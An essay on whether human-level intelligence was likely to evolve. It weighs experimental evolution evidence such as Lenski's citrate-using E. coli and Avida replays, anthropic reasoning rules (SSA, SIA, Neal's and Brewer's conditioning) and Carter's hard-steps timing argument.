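In January 2003 a researcher noticed that one flask had turned cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination and restarted the population from a frozen sample, but it turned cloudy again because the *E. coli* were growing on citrate. Zachary Blount, then a student of Lenski's, searched the older samples and found no citrate users in the first 31,000 generations, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*. Citrate users made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 and 19% a thousand generations later, and then nearly disappeared. Stronger citrate users took over after generation 33,000, and the population grew several times larger.

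There were two possible explanations for why only one population in twelve had done this, and so late. The trait might have depended on an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made the trait easier to evolve. If the first explanation is correct, bacteria from every stage of the population's history should have the same small chance of evolving the trait, whereas under the second, later bacteria should have a better chance.

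Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by restarting the population from many points in its past. In the first round, four of 72 populations regained the trait, all from bacteria frozen at about generation 30,500 or later. In two larger rounds, five of 340 restarts and eight of 2,800 succeeded. None of the seventeen successes came from bacteria frozen before generation 20,000. Blount adds that no citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations.

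This is strong evidence that earlier mutations made citrate use possible. But it was still unlikely to evolve, since only about one restart in 190 succeeded, even counting those from later bacteria.

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) identified the mutation that switched on citrate use. An accidental duplication left two copies of a stretch of DNA side by side, which put the transporter gene next to a promoter (a sequence that turns genes on) that works when oxygen is present. Extra copies of this new arrangement then strengthened the trait. Before the trait appeared, at least three separate branches had coexisted in the population for more than 10,000 generations. All three contained bacteria able to evolve citrate use, though some branches did so more readily than others, and Blount and colleagues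 infer that more than one enabling mutation was involved.

Some of the enabling mutations had adapted some of the bacteria to feed on acetate, which *E. coli* releases as waste when it feeds on glucose. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* that this adaptation changed the cells' metabolism so that access to citrate, previously harmful, became slightly helpful. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) found in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* that citrate use would have given even the original ancestor a small advantage. In the early generations, however, mutations that improved growth on glucose gave a much larger advantage, and bacteria carrying them would have driven out any weak citrate user. By generation 31,000 such large improvements had become rare,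 so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

### The challenge from direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, argued that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. They gave *E. coli* citrate as its only food, or added just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, and then left the bacteria hungry for a week or more at a time. Citrate use evolved independently 46 times, the first within about twelve generations. In one nine-week test at Lenski's citrate concentration, it evolved in 15 of 16 flasks of a common laboratory strain and in 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's ancestral strain. Lenski's strain used citrate only weakly because a genetic defect stops it from recovering succinate, a nutrient that leaves the cell as citrate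 enters.

Their explanation for the delay is plausible. Early citrate users grow slowly, and Lenski's laboratory favors fast growers by discarding 99% of the bacteria every day and moving the rest into fresh glucose. In the 2018 review, Blount and colleagues reply that the new citrate users appeared only under "prolonged, intense, and focused selection".

The two sets of results are compatible because Van Hofwegen and colleagues kept the ancestor and changed the environment, whereas the restarts compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions. The direct-selection experiments show that the trait is easy to evolve when citrate is nearly the only food, but they can't explain why bacteria from after generation 20,000 succeeded where earlier ones failed. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also estimate that the two necessary mutations would occur together in about one cell in 100 trillion,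 which could explain a long wait but not a change in the odds along the way. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) accept that no second population has evolved the trait in the two decades since, but still dispute the conclusion that its evolution was contingent.

The odds of evolving citrate use depended heavily on the environment. The same ancestor evolved it in half of the flasks within nine weeks under one set of conditions, and in one flask out of twelve over three decades under another. Whether human-level intelligence was likely to evolve similarly depends on how strongly and steadily natural environments rewarded small increases in intelligence, which nobody has measured.

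Conway Morris expects all of Lenski's populations to use citrate eventually, Nautilus reports. By 2018, eleven populations had gone 65,000 generations without the trait, and one had evolved it after about 31,000. If the chance per generation were constant, the average wait would be about 750,000 generations, or about 300 years at the laboratory's pace. But with only one success, any average from about 55 to 12,000 years fits the data reasonably well. The restarts also suggest that the chance is not constant, and a population's history could lower or raise it.

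### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Michael Travisano and colleagues (1995) found a way to measure how much adaptation, chance and history each contribute. They took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. Adaptation appears as a change in the average of all 36. Chance appears as differences between the three populations that share a clone, because they began identical. History appears as differences between populations founded from different clones, beyond those that chance would produce.

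Suppose, with invented numbers, that one family ends with fitness values of 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22, and another with 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21. Both families average 1.20, so none of the variation is due to history, and the small spread within each family is due to chance. If the second family had ended at 1.39, 1.40 and 1.41, most of the variation would be due to history.

The clones differed greatly in their fitness on maltose at the start, even though they had all adapted to glucose in similar ways. After 1,000 generations, the populations had reached similar fitness regardless of their history. Cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness, still depended much more on history and chance.

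In this respect, intelligence is more like cell size than fitness. Fitness is success at reproducing by any means, so two populations can reach the same fitness through different traits. An animal can succeed by becoming faster, better armoured or more fertile without becoming cleverer. Experiments in which populations repeatedly evolve similar fitness are therefore weak evidence that any particular trait would evolve repeatedly. They would be better evidence for intelligence if greater intelligence were nearly always the best available way to raise fitness, but the many successful animals with small brains count against that.

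An outcome can also repeat reliably and still be hard to predict. In another of Lenski's populations, Robert Woods and colleagues (2011) compared early members of a lineage that later took over with early members of one that died out. The eventual winners were less fit at the time, so a forecast based on fitness would have picked the wrong lineage. The same lineage won again in most replays because it was more likely to produce very helpful mutations later on.

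### Evolution inside a computer

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for processing time and memory. In Avida, the most widely used system, a program copies itself faster if it can perform logic operations that the experimenter rewards. Researchers can record every mutation and run hundreds of replays, much as AI researchers can train one model many times from different random starts.

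In *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (2021), Jason Bundy, Charles Ofria and Lenski used Avida to test whether a long past makes a population harder to redirect. They evolved ten populations from one ancestor, took organisms from an early, a middle and a late point in each, and replayed evolution from all of these in two new environments. In the environment that rewarded some of the same abilities as the old one, history affected final fitness as much as adaptation did among the populations with the longest past. In the other, which rewarded different abilities, a long past did not hold adaptation back. Program length, which selection barely affected, depended mostly on history and chance in both environments.

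An earlier Avida experiment shows that evolving a difficult operation can depend on rewards for simpler ones. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded an operation called "equals", which checks whether two strings of binary digits match. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded "equals" alone. The successful populations evolved it in different ways, some of which involved mutations that were harmful when they first appeared. In a later study by Arthur Covert and colleagues (2013), four of 50 populations evolved "equals", and Nautilus reports that all four had first accumulated many harmful mutations.

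If each stage on the way to human-level intelligence helped animals survive, as better memory or social learning plausibly would, the first of the 2003 conditions is the better comparison. A replay would then have a fair chance of success by one route or another. The odds could be far lower if some stage did more to harm survival than to help it. The digital experiments can't show which comparison applies to real animals, because the experimenters decided what to reward.

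### How repeatable the experiments are overall

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including viruses, bacteria and some multicellular organisms. Thirty-five used parallel replays, 14 compared populations with different histories, and only five restarted evolution from earlier points, with a few studies using more than one design. Populations that began alike usually evolved in the same general direction. In one exception, five populations of algae grown in extra carbon dioxide evolved two starkly different responses. Populations matched best in overall fitness, less well in their other traits, and least well in their exact mutations. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that history affected the viruses' genes but not their visible traits.

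Populations also converged less when they had been apart for longer or had evolved in less similar surroundings. The reviewers see the same tendency in nature, where close relatives evolve alike more often than distant ones. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a kind of lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but woodpeckers use a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and one very long finger. If the tendency holds for brains, a replay that starts with apes should resemble the original much more closely than one that starts with worms. However, the reviewers chose studies for their variety, and the studies differ too much for anyone to calculate what share of evolution repeats.

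Biologists often explain these results by picturing evolution as a climb through a landscape where height represents fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill. If there is a single peak, every population ends up there, but if there are several, early mutations can decide which one a population climbs. Moving to a higher peak would mean going down first, and selection works against that. Nautilus describes an experiment by David Liu's group at Harvard, in which identical groups of viruses evolved the same kind of enzyme under the same pressure. Some evolved a precise version, while others got stuck with a poorer one. Separate peaks exist only because a mutation's effect can depend on which others are present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* notes that if every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, the order of mutations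 would not matter.

Newer experiments are consistent with this. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, report that the history of *E. coli* populations limited how far they could diversify. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes starving populations in which some mutations helped only after others had occurred, yet the populations evolved in closely parallel ways. A step can depend entirely on an earlier one and still occur in nearly every replay, if the earlier one does. Human-level intelligence could therefore have needed many earlier steps, as Gould said, and that alone would not make it improbable.

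### What the experiments cannot show about brains

The experiments are too short to detect rare events that matter over the history of life. By 2018, Lenski's twelve populations had gone through a combined total of about 780,000 generations. An innovation that a population makes once in a billion generations on average would have had less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in any of the twelve, so researchers couldn't distinguish it from one that never happens. But in nature, bacteria dividing once a day would go through a billion generations in under three million years.

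The flasks are also poor places to look for anything like intelligence. Lenski deliberately kept them simple, with steady temperatures, a fixed daily routine and no predators. Biologists usually explain large brains by the need to find scattered food, cope with changing surroundings or deal with other members of a group, and the flasks present almost none of these challenges. So it means little that no population evolved more complex behaviour.

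Citrate use was a simple change as well. The bacteria already had the transporter and needed only to switch it on in new conditions, then refine the result. A larger and better brain involves many genes and also development, the process by which an embryo builds the organ from a single cell. The 2018 review largely leaves out development, partly because most of its evidence comes from microbes, which undergo little development. Development could make brain evolution more repeatable by steering mutations towards a few workable forms, or less repeatable by closing off forms that a different ancestor could have reached.

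A few experiments have selected directly for brain size. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies, using three separate populations for each direction. After only two generations, the large-brained fish had brains about 9% bigger than the small-brained fish, and large-brained females did better on a test of learning about quantities. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Brain size can therefore rise quickly and repeatedly, at least in guppies and over a small range. But the experimenters chose which fish would breed, so the result doesn't show how often the benefits of a larger brain outweigh the lost offspring in the wild.

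## What our own existence can tell us

An experimenter with twelve flasks can count the ones in which nothing happened, but we can't count the planets where human-level intelligence never evolved. The only planet whose history we know in detail is one where it did evolve, and a planet where it never evolved has no one to record that.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with two extreme hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life also produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no smooth path, and evolution needs such extraordinary luck that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level intelligence. Yet under either hypothesis, every civilisation that compares the two will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

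Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. The existence of bats is some evidence that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve, but the observation selection effect makes the same inference about intelligence suspect. Philosophers disagree about whether this effect means that our own existence provides no evidence at all, and most of the debate concerns two rules.

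### A coin toss that decides how many people exist

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the rules with a case they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into or contact another room, but everyone knows the set-up. A woman learns she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

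The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if randomly drawn from all actual observers in a chosen reference class. Here the class is everyone God created. Before the woman sees her room number, she has no reason to favour either outcome, so the probability of heads is ½. A randomly drawn person is certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but has a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1/100, if it landed tails. Once the woman sees that she is in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads is therefore (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100), which is 100/101, or about 99%.

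The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine it with SSA, and "SIA" below means the combination. The woman multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would then be in her situation, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Before she sees her number, ten people would be in her situation if the coin landed heads and a thousand if it landed tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once she knows she is in the first ten rooms, ten people share her situation on either outcome, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

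| Rule | Probability of heads before she sees her number | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Betting gives some support to SIA. If God repeated the toss many times, half of the people in the first ten rooms would be there after the coin landed heads. If they all followed SSA and bet $99 to win $1 on heads, they would lose heavily as a group. A defender of SSA can answer that God tossed the coin only once, and that people should give a fair coin even odds until they learn something that distinguishes the outcomes.

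The same disagreement arises over the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, and she can't remember an earlier waking. Some philosophers think that on waking she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of all wakings would follow heads. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive.

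Shulman gives the example of a radio station that calls one number from the phone directory if a coin lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. This supports SIA only if existing is like getting a call. People in the directory exist whether or not the station calls them, and most of them get no call. But there is no directory of possible people, and those who are never created can't notice that they were left out. Much of the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

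### What the rules imply about evolution

Suppose the reference class for SSA is all intelligent beings that evolved. Whether Hard or Non-hard Intelligence is true, they all come from planets where intelligence evolved. Human existence alone therefore does not favour either hypothesis, provided that both make it likely that intelligent life evolves somewhere.

Under SSA, other facts can still count as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who gives equal odds to two theories about echolocation. On one theory, it exists on 1% of planets with observers like us, and on the other, it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first. Human ancestors did not need echolocation, so nothing guaranteed that humans would find it here. By contrast, anything necessary for intelligence will appear in the history of every observer's planet, however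 improbable it was. That could include the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, and even the layout of the Solar System.

This is why learning and tool use in octopuses and crows are better evidence than the same abilities in apes. But a trait outside our ancestry avoids the bias only if it did not depend on the same luck as we did. Suppose large brains could evolve on land only after an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs but not the ancestors of mammals and birds. Any human observer would then find that such an asteroid had hit the Earth, and would also be more likely to find clever crows and elephants. Those animals would show that large brains evolve readily after such an impact, but not how many planets have had such an impact. Evidence from octopuses would be less biased, since they evolved in the sea.

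Under SSA the date at which humans appeared is also evidence, which the physicist Brandon Carter used to argue that intelligent life is rare.

SIA gives a much stronger answer. There would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us under Non-hard Intelligence as under Hard Intelligence, so someone who began with even odds should now consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Biological evidence could hardly reverse this. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if it favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on Non-hard Intelligence. In his slides, Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument".

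Even so, SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. It favours hypotheses that predict more observers with our evidence, which includes a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce us and a galaxy with no visible aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, most civilisations would appear early in their planets' history, and many would have obvious neighbours. SIA therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes a few billion years to evolve and does so on many life-bearing planets but not all.

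It also favours explanations of why we see no aliens that allow for many observers. There can be many observers who see no aliens if civilisations evolve often but cannot travel between stars, or nearly always destroy themselves first, but there are few if intelligence rarely evolves. Someone who initially gave explanations in which civilisations evolve often a probability of only 0.1% would end up strongly preferring them.

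### The choice of reference class

The main objection to SSA is that its answers depend on the reference class, and there is no generally accepted way to choose one. If the woman in the coin toss includes in her reference class only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 instead of 100/101. Shulman asks which reference class the Earth belongs to. If it is typical of all planets, intelligence is probably common, but if it is typical only of planets with civilisations, the fact that intelligence evolved here is almost no evidence of how common it is.

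The best-known consequence of SSA is the doomsday argument. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that a person knows she is among the first 200 billion. If her reference class is all humans, she is a thousand times more likely to be this early under the smaller total, so the odds of early extinction rise a thousandfold. If she instead includes all intelligent species, and believes there are many, the argument becomes one about how long such species usually last.

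Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, considers stranger cases. In one, Adam and Eve know that if Eve conceives, billions of descendants will follow. Under SSA, they can be almost certain that she won't conceive, because otherwise they would be extraordinarily early among all humans.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, the estimate someone starts with before seeing the evidence. People can reasonably differ over priors, so perhaps they can differ over classes too. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses a belief about the world and a reference class does not, and he is right that these are different kinds of choice. Bostrom's later work applies the rule to moments in an observer's life instead of whole lives. Narrower classes can then avoid some of the strange results, but someone still has to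 choose the class.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA cancels the doomsday argument. The longer future contains a thousand times as many people, so SIA raises its odds by a factor of a thousand, which offsets the equal reduction under SSA. Ken Olum defends SIA on these grounds in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, which *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) quotes. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one saying that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and the other that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second is already about a trillion times more likely. Shulman and Bostrom add that under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny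 probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain that we live in one. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* calls the Presumptuous Philosopher a serious problem for SIA.

One reply is that SSA can lead to equally extreme confidence. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* argues this using an extreme version of Sleeping Beauty, and a modified coin toss shows the same thing. If tails creates ten trillion people, then under SSA anyone in the first ten rooms should give odds of a trillion to one that a fair coin landed heads. Under SIA, the same person should give even odds.

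Olum also suggests giving theories a lower initial probability in proportion to the size of the universe they predict, which would cancel the philosopher's trillion-to-one odds in favour of the larger universe. Neal finds this rather contrived. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković argue that Olum's defence of SIA fails, and that one can reject SIA without accepting the doomsday argument.

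Neal's own reply bears most directly on evolution. He separates theories that differ over the size of the universe from theories that differ over how densely observers occupy it. His example of the second kind is the astronomer Marochnik's proposal that Earth-like planets form only in one narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains 1% of the stars, and the rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Under SIA, the odds of Marochnik's theory first fall from even to 100 to 1 against, because it implies fewer observers. If astronomers then find that the sun lies in the zone, the odds rise a hundredfold, back to even. Under SSA, the odds start even, and the same discovery makes them 100 to 1 in favour.

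Neal thinks even odds are correct, and compares the case to a theory that a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes. Finding the fish in a nearby lake that happens to be acidic does not support this theory over one that allows the fish in any lake. To test it, we would have to look in other lakes. Neal also imagines that a few conscious beings live in the atmosphere of every star, and would think about planets with humans as we think about lakes with fish. If we had the same information as these beings, we ought to agree with them, and under SIA we do. Under SSA we can agree with them only if the reference class includes both kinds of being. The star-beings must also favour Marochnik's theory from the start, merely because they would make up a larger share of all observers if it were true.

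Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ over the share of planets with observers, so Neal's defence of SIA applies to them. It does not justify the philosopher's reasoning in Bostrom's story, because the two theories there can differ over the size of the universe, and Neal finds no clear answer in that case.

### Neal's Full Non-Indexical Conditioning

When someone applies SIA and SSA together, the choice of reference class stops mattering. SIA multiplies a hypothesis's probability by the number of observers in the class, and SSA divides by the same number, which leaves only the number of people who have observed exactly what the reasoner has. Neal concludes that both rules are unnecessary and proposes Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC) instead. Under FNC, the reasoner conditions on the fact that someone in the universe has all her memories, but not on the indexical fact that she is that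 person.

Neal gives the example of an experiment that has recruited between one and twenty people, with every number equally likely. Each subject, alone in a room, flips a coin three times. One of them gets heads, tails, tails and wants to estimate how many subjects there are. If she considers only that somebody got this sequence, twenty subjects are about seven times as likely as one. But she also knows many other details about herself, such as her age, her school and her taste in music. The chance that any given subject matches her in every respect is tiny, so the chance that somebody does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. Twenty subjects are then twenty times as likely as one, with probabilities of 9.5% and 0.48%. She would get the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit her.

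Planets with intelligent life are like subjects in this experiment. The more such planets there are, the more likely one of them is to produce a person with a particular set of memories, so FNC favours easy evolution about as strongly as SIA does.

Neal limits this effect by considering that other species might interfere. Let *p* be the chance that a person with one's memories arises if no other species interferes. Anything that raises *p*, such as life starting easily, also produces more alien species that could colonise the Earth or make themselves known. If the expected number of interfering species is *k* times *p*, the chance that such a person exists is *p* × e^(−*kp*), which is highest when the expected number is one. FNC then favours moderately common intelligence, and our failure to see aliens is not very surprising.

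Interference also weakens the argument that any particular step was easy. Neal considers one factor, such as the chance that single-celled life leads to multicellular life, with an average initial estimate of 0.111. Without interference, FNC raises the estimate to 0.137. With a high potential for interference, it stays at 0.111. But Neal assumed that this probability was already known to within about a factor of six, so the estimate could not change much. Hard Intelligence involves far greater uncertainty.

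A more serious difficulty is that FNC stops working if the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe, someone with any given set of memories almost certainly exists, whatever else is true, so their existence is no longer evidence. Neal estimates that a second person with the same memories becomes likely only in a universe about 10^(30 billion) times larger than the part we can see, and he suggests ignoring the infinite case for now. This is a large concession because he also says that most current cosmological theories favour an infinite universe.

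### Full Indexical Conditioning

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a preprint, develop an alternative that Neal had mentioned and rejected. Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC) also begins with a reasoner's complete memories, but it adds a step in which someone selects her at random from all the observers in the universe. The likelihood of a hypothesis, meaning how probable it makes the evidence, is then a product of two terms:

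P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists)

The first term is the one FNC uses, and the second resembles SSA. Brewer and colleagues illustrate the method with Alice, who was born in Wales and has spent her life in a jail cell. She knows that Wales and the United States exist but has never learned their populations. Each Welsh person has some tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every detail, so the chance that she exists is ε times the population of Wales. The chance of selecting her is one divided by the combined population of the two countries. The product is ε times the Welsh share of the combined population. Alice's being Welsh is therefore evidence that this share is large, but it is not direct evidence of how large the combined population is.

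If Alice began by considering every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, she gave a probability of 1/2 to Wales being the larger country. Weighting each share by its own size raises that probability to 3/4. The United States is in fact much larger, so her evidence has misled her, as unrepresentative evidence can with any statistical method.

Brewer and colleagues claim that this approach largely removes the problem of reference classes. Suppose the selection covers the whole United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood is now the Welsh share of this larger population, which is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. Alice's evidence bears on both proportions, and the larger class only adds another unknown. The class must still be large enough for the question, so to estimate what share of British people are Welsh, she needs one that includes all of Britain. If she counts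 only herself, the selection term disappears and FIC becomes FNC. The preprint's argument is informal, and Brewer and colleagues leave a full theory of reference classes to later work.

They then apply the method to the abundance of life. Suppose there are *N* suitable planets, each with the same chance *q* of producing conscious observers. If *M* observers exist, the chance that one of them is Alice is *M* × ε, and the chance of then selecting her is 1/*M*. *M* cancels out, as long as there is at least one observer. The likelihood is therefore ε × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*), which is ε times the probability that at least one observer exists.

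For illustration, Brewer and colleagues set *N* at a million. Somebody then almost certainly exists if *q* is one in a thousand, but the probability falls to 63% if *q* is one in a million and 0.1% if *q* is one in a billion. Alice's existence is therefore evidence against values of *q* well below 1/*N*, but does little to distinguish between values above it. With FNC, by contrast, someone who began by giving equal weight to every power of ten would become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, merely because she exists. Brewer and colleagues consider that unreasonable.

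Their formula counts heavily against Hard Intelligence if the universe is small. Neal roughly estimates that the part of the universe we can see has 10²² stars. If that were everything, with one suitable planet per star, the chance that any observers existed under Hard Intelligence would be at most about 10⁻⁹⁷⁸. The hypothesis remains plausible only if the universe is vastly larger. FIC thus treats the existence of at least one observer as evidence, whereas some philosophers would assume it from the start. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) also treats life's existence as evidence, and acknowledges that its main argument depends on doing so.

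Particular facts about observers can be more informative than our existence alone. Humans live near a sun-like star, although red dwarfs are much more common. Brewer and colleagues take this as evidence against most observers living around red dwarfs. The evidence concerns where most individuals live rather than where most civilisations are, because a few very populous civilisations near sun-like stars could also explain our location.

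The choice of reference class still matters for the evolution of intelligence. Brewer and colleagues use conscious observers as the class and deliberately leave the term vague. If it includes only beings with human-level intelligence, their existence is little evidence of how often they evolve. If it also includes crows and octopuses, the likelihood depends on the share of conscious beings with human-level intelligence, and being human favours hypotheses on which that share is large. Suppose Hard Intelligence requires extraordinary luck only after brains like a crow's have evolved. Almost all conscious animals would then live on planets without a human-level species, so finding oneself human would count against the hypothesis nearly as heavily as it does under SIA.

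Brewer and colleagues could reply that we need the broader class to ask how often minds like a crow's lead to minds like ours. But with that class, FIC is neutral only about the steps that led to the first conscious animals, and it strongly favours an easy path from those animals to us.

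## The timing of intelligence on Earth

The Earth became habitable about 4.4 billion years ago, but a species capable of science appeared only very recently. The brightening Sun will make the planet unfit for complex life in roughly another billion years. In 1983 Brandon Carter argued from these dates that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. If he is right, most planets like the Earth never produce intelligence, and the Earth is one of the few exceptions.

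### Carter's argument

Carter compared three lengths of time. The average wait is how long evolution would take, on average, to produce scientific observers on a planet like Earth if the planet lasted forever. The actual wait is how long it took on Earth. The window is how long the planet stays habitable.

Carter starts from the premise that nobody can calculate the average wait from biology. Shulman and Bostrom express this as a very broad prior, under which the average wait could be a million years, a trillion years or far more, and only a small share of the probability lies between one and ten billion years. Carter then assumes that the average wait is unrelated to the window, because the wait depends on mutation and selection while the window depends on how fast the Sun burns its hydrogen. It would be a coincidence if the two were about equal, so the average wait is probably either much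 shorter or much longer than the window.

If the average time intelligence takes to evolve were much shorter than the time a planet stays habitable, observers would usually appear early, and we should expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. If it is much longer, nearly all planets never produce observers, so no one is there to see the failure. On the few planets that do, intelligence must evolve before the habitable period ends, and it may well arrive late. Carter concluded that the average wait is much longer than the habitable period.

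The table shows how this works for a window of 5.5 billion years, if intelligence has the same chance of evolving in every year. The last column gives the share of planets with intelligence on which it evolves in the final 1.1 billion years, as it did on Earth.

| Average wait | Chance that intelligence evolves within the window | Share of successes that come in the last 1.1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
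| 100 million years | Almost 100% | Less than 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 1 billion years | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 5.5 billion years | 63% | 13% |
| 100 billion years | 5% | 20% |
| A trillion trillion years | About 1 in 200 trillion | 20% |

Our late arrival is strong evidence against an average wait of 100 million years, and fairly strong evidence against a billion. But it hardly distinguishes 100 billion years from a trillion trillion, so any estimate of how rare intelligence is depends mostly on the prior. Suppose someone considers every order of magnitude for the average wait equally likely, up to a trillion years. After learning when humans arrived, she should be about 90% sure that the average wait exceeds the window. If she had set the limit at 10³⁰ years instead, the same evidence should leave her about 88% sure that the average wait exceeds a trillion years, which the first limit ruled out.

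Counting only the planets where intelligence evolved follows the self-sampling assumption (SSA). The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours an intermediate difficulty of evolving intelligence. Under SIA, the best single estimate of the average time intelligence takes to evolve is the time it took on Earth, about 4.4 billion years.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tests Carter's assumption that unrelated times seldom coincide. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 fall within a factor of ten of one year, and the average rate of coincidence across three such comparisons is 2.6%. This supports the assumption less than it appears to, because half-lives range so widely, from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, that few will lie near any given value. Nobody knows whether evolutionary waiting times vary as widely.

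### The mathematics of hard steps

Carter suggested that the average wait is long because evolution had to take a few hard steps. A step is hard if it is necessary for intelligence and its expected wait is longer than the window. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen. Easy steps may also be necessary, but they happen almost automatically and take little time.

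Suppose that a hard step has a small, constant chance λ₁ per billion years. The chance that it happens by time *t* is then about λ₁*t*. If a second step, with chance λ₂, can happen only after the first, one has to add up the chances over every moment *s* at which the first might have happened. The integral of λ₁*s* × λ₂ from 0 to *t* is λ₁λ₂*t*²/2. Each further step raises the power of *t* by one, so for *n* steps:

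P(all *n* steps by time *t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × *t*ⁿ/*n*!

On a planet that completes all the steps within its window *T*, the chance that it had already done so by time *t* is this expression divided by its value at *T*. The unknown chances cancel out, leaving (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. The average finishing time is *nT*/(*n* + 1), so the average time left is *T*/(*n* + 1). The result is the same for *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the last piece is the time left.

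With a window of 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion left, the best match is four hard steps, since 5.5/5 = 1.1.

| Hard steps | Average time left | Chance of finishing at least as early as humans did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 billion years | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 billion years | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 billion years | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 billion years | About 1 in 5 billion |

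The figure for seven steps, for example, is (4.4/5.5)⁷, or 21%. The estimate of four steps is rough, because our date of arrival is only about twice as probable with four hard steps as with one. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis by the geophysicist David Waltham in which any number of steps up to twelve fits the data.

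The model is much better at ruling out large numbers of hard steps. If even a hundred of Gould's thousands of improbable stages had been hard in Carter's sense, humans would almost certainly have arrived within the last few percent of the window. But the model applies only to steps that have repeated chances to occur. An asteroid impact that happens to spare one group of animals and not another adds no waiting time, so the dates can't show how many such accidents there were.

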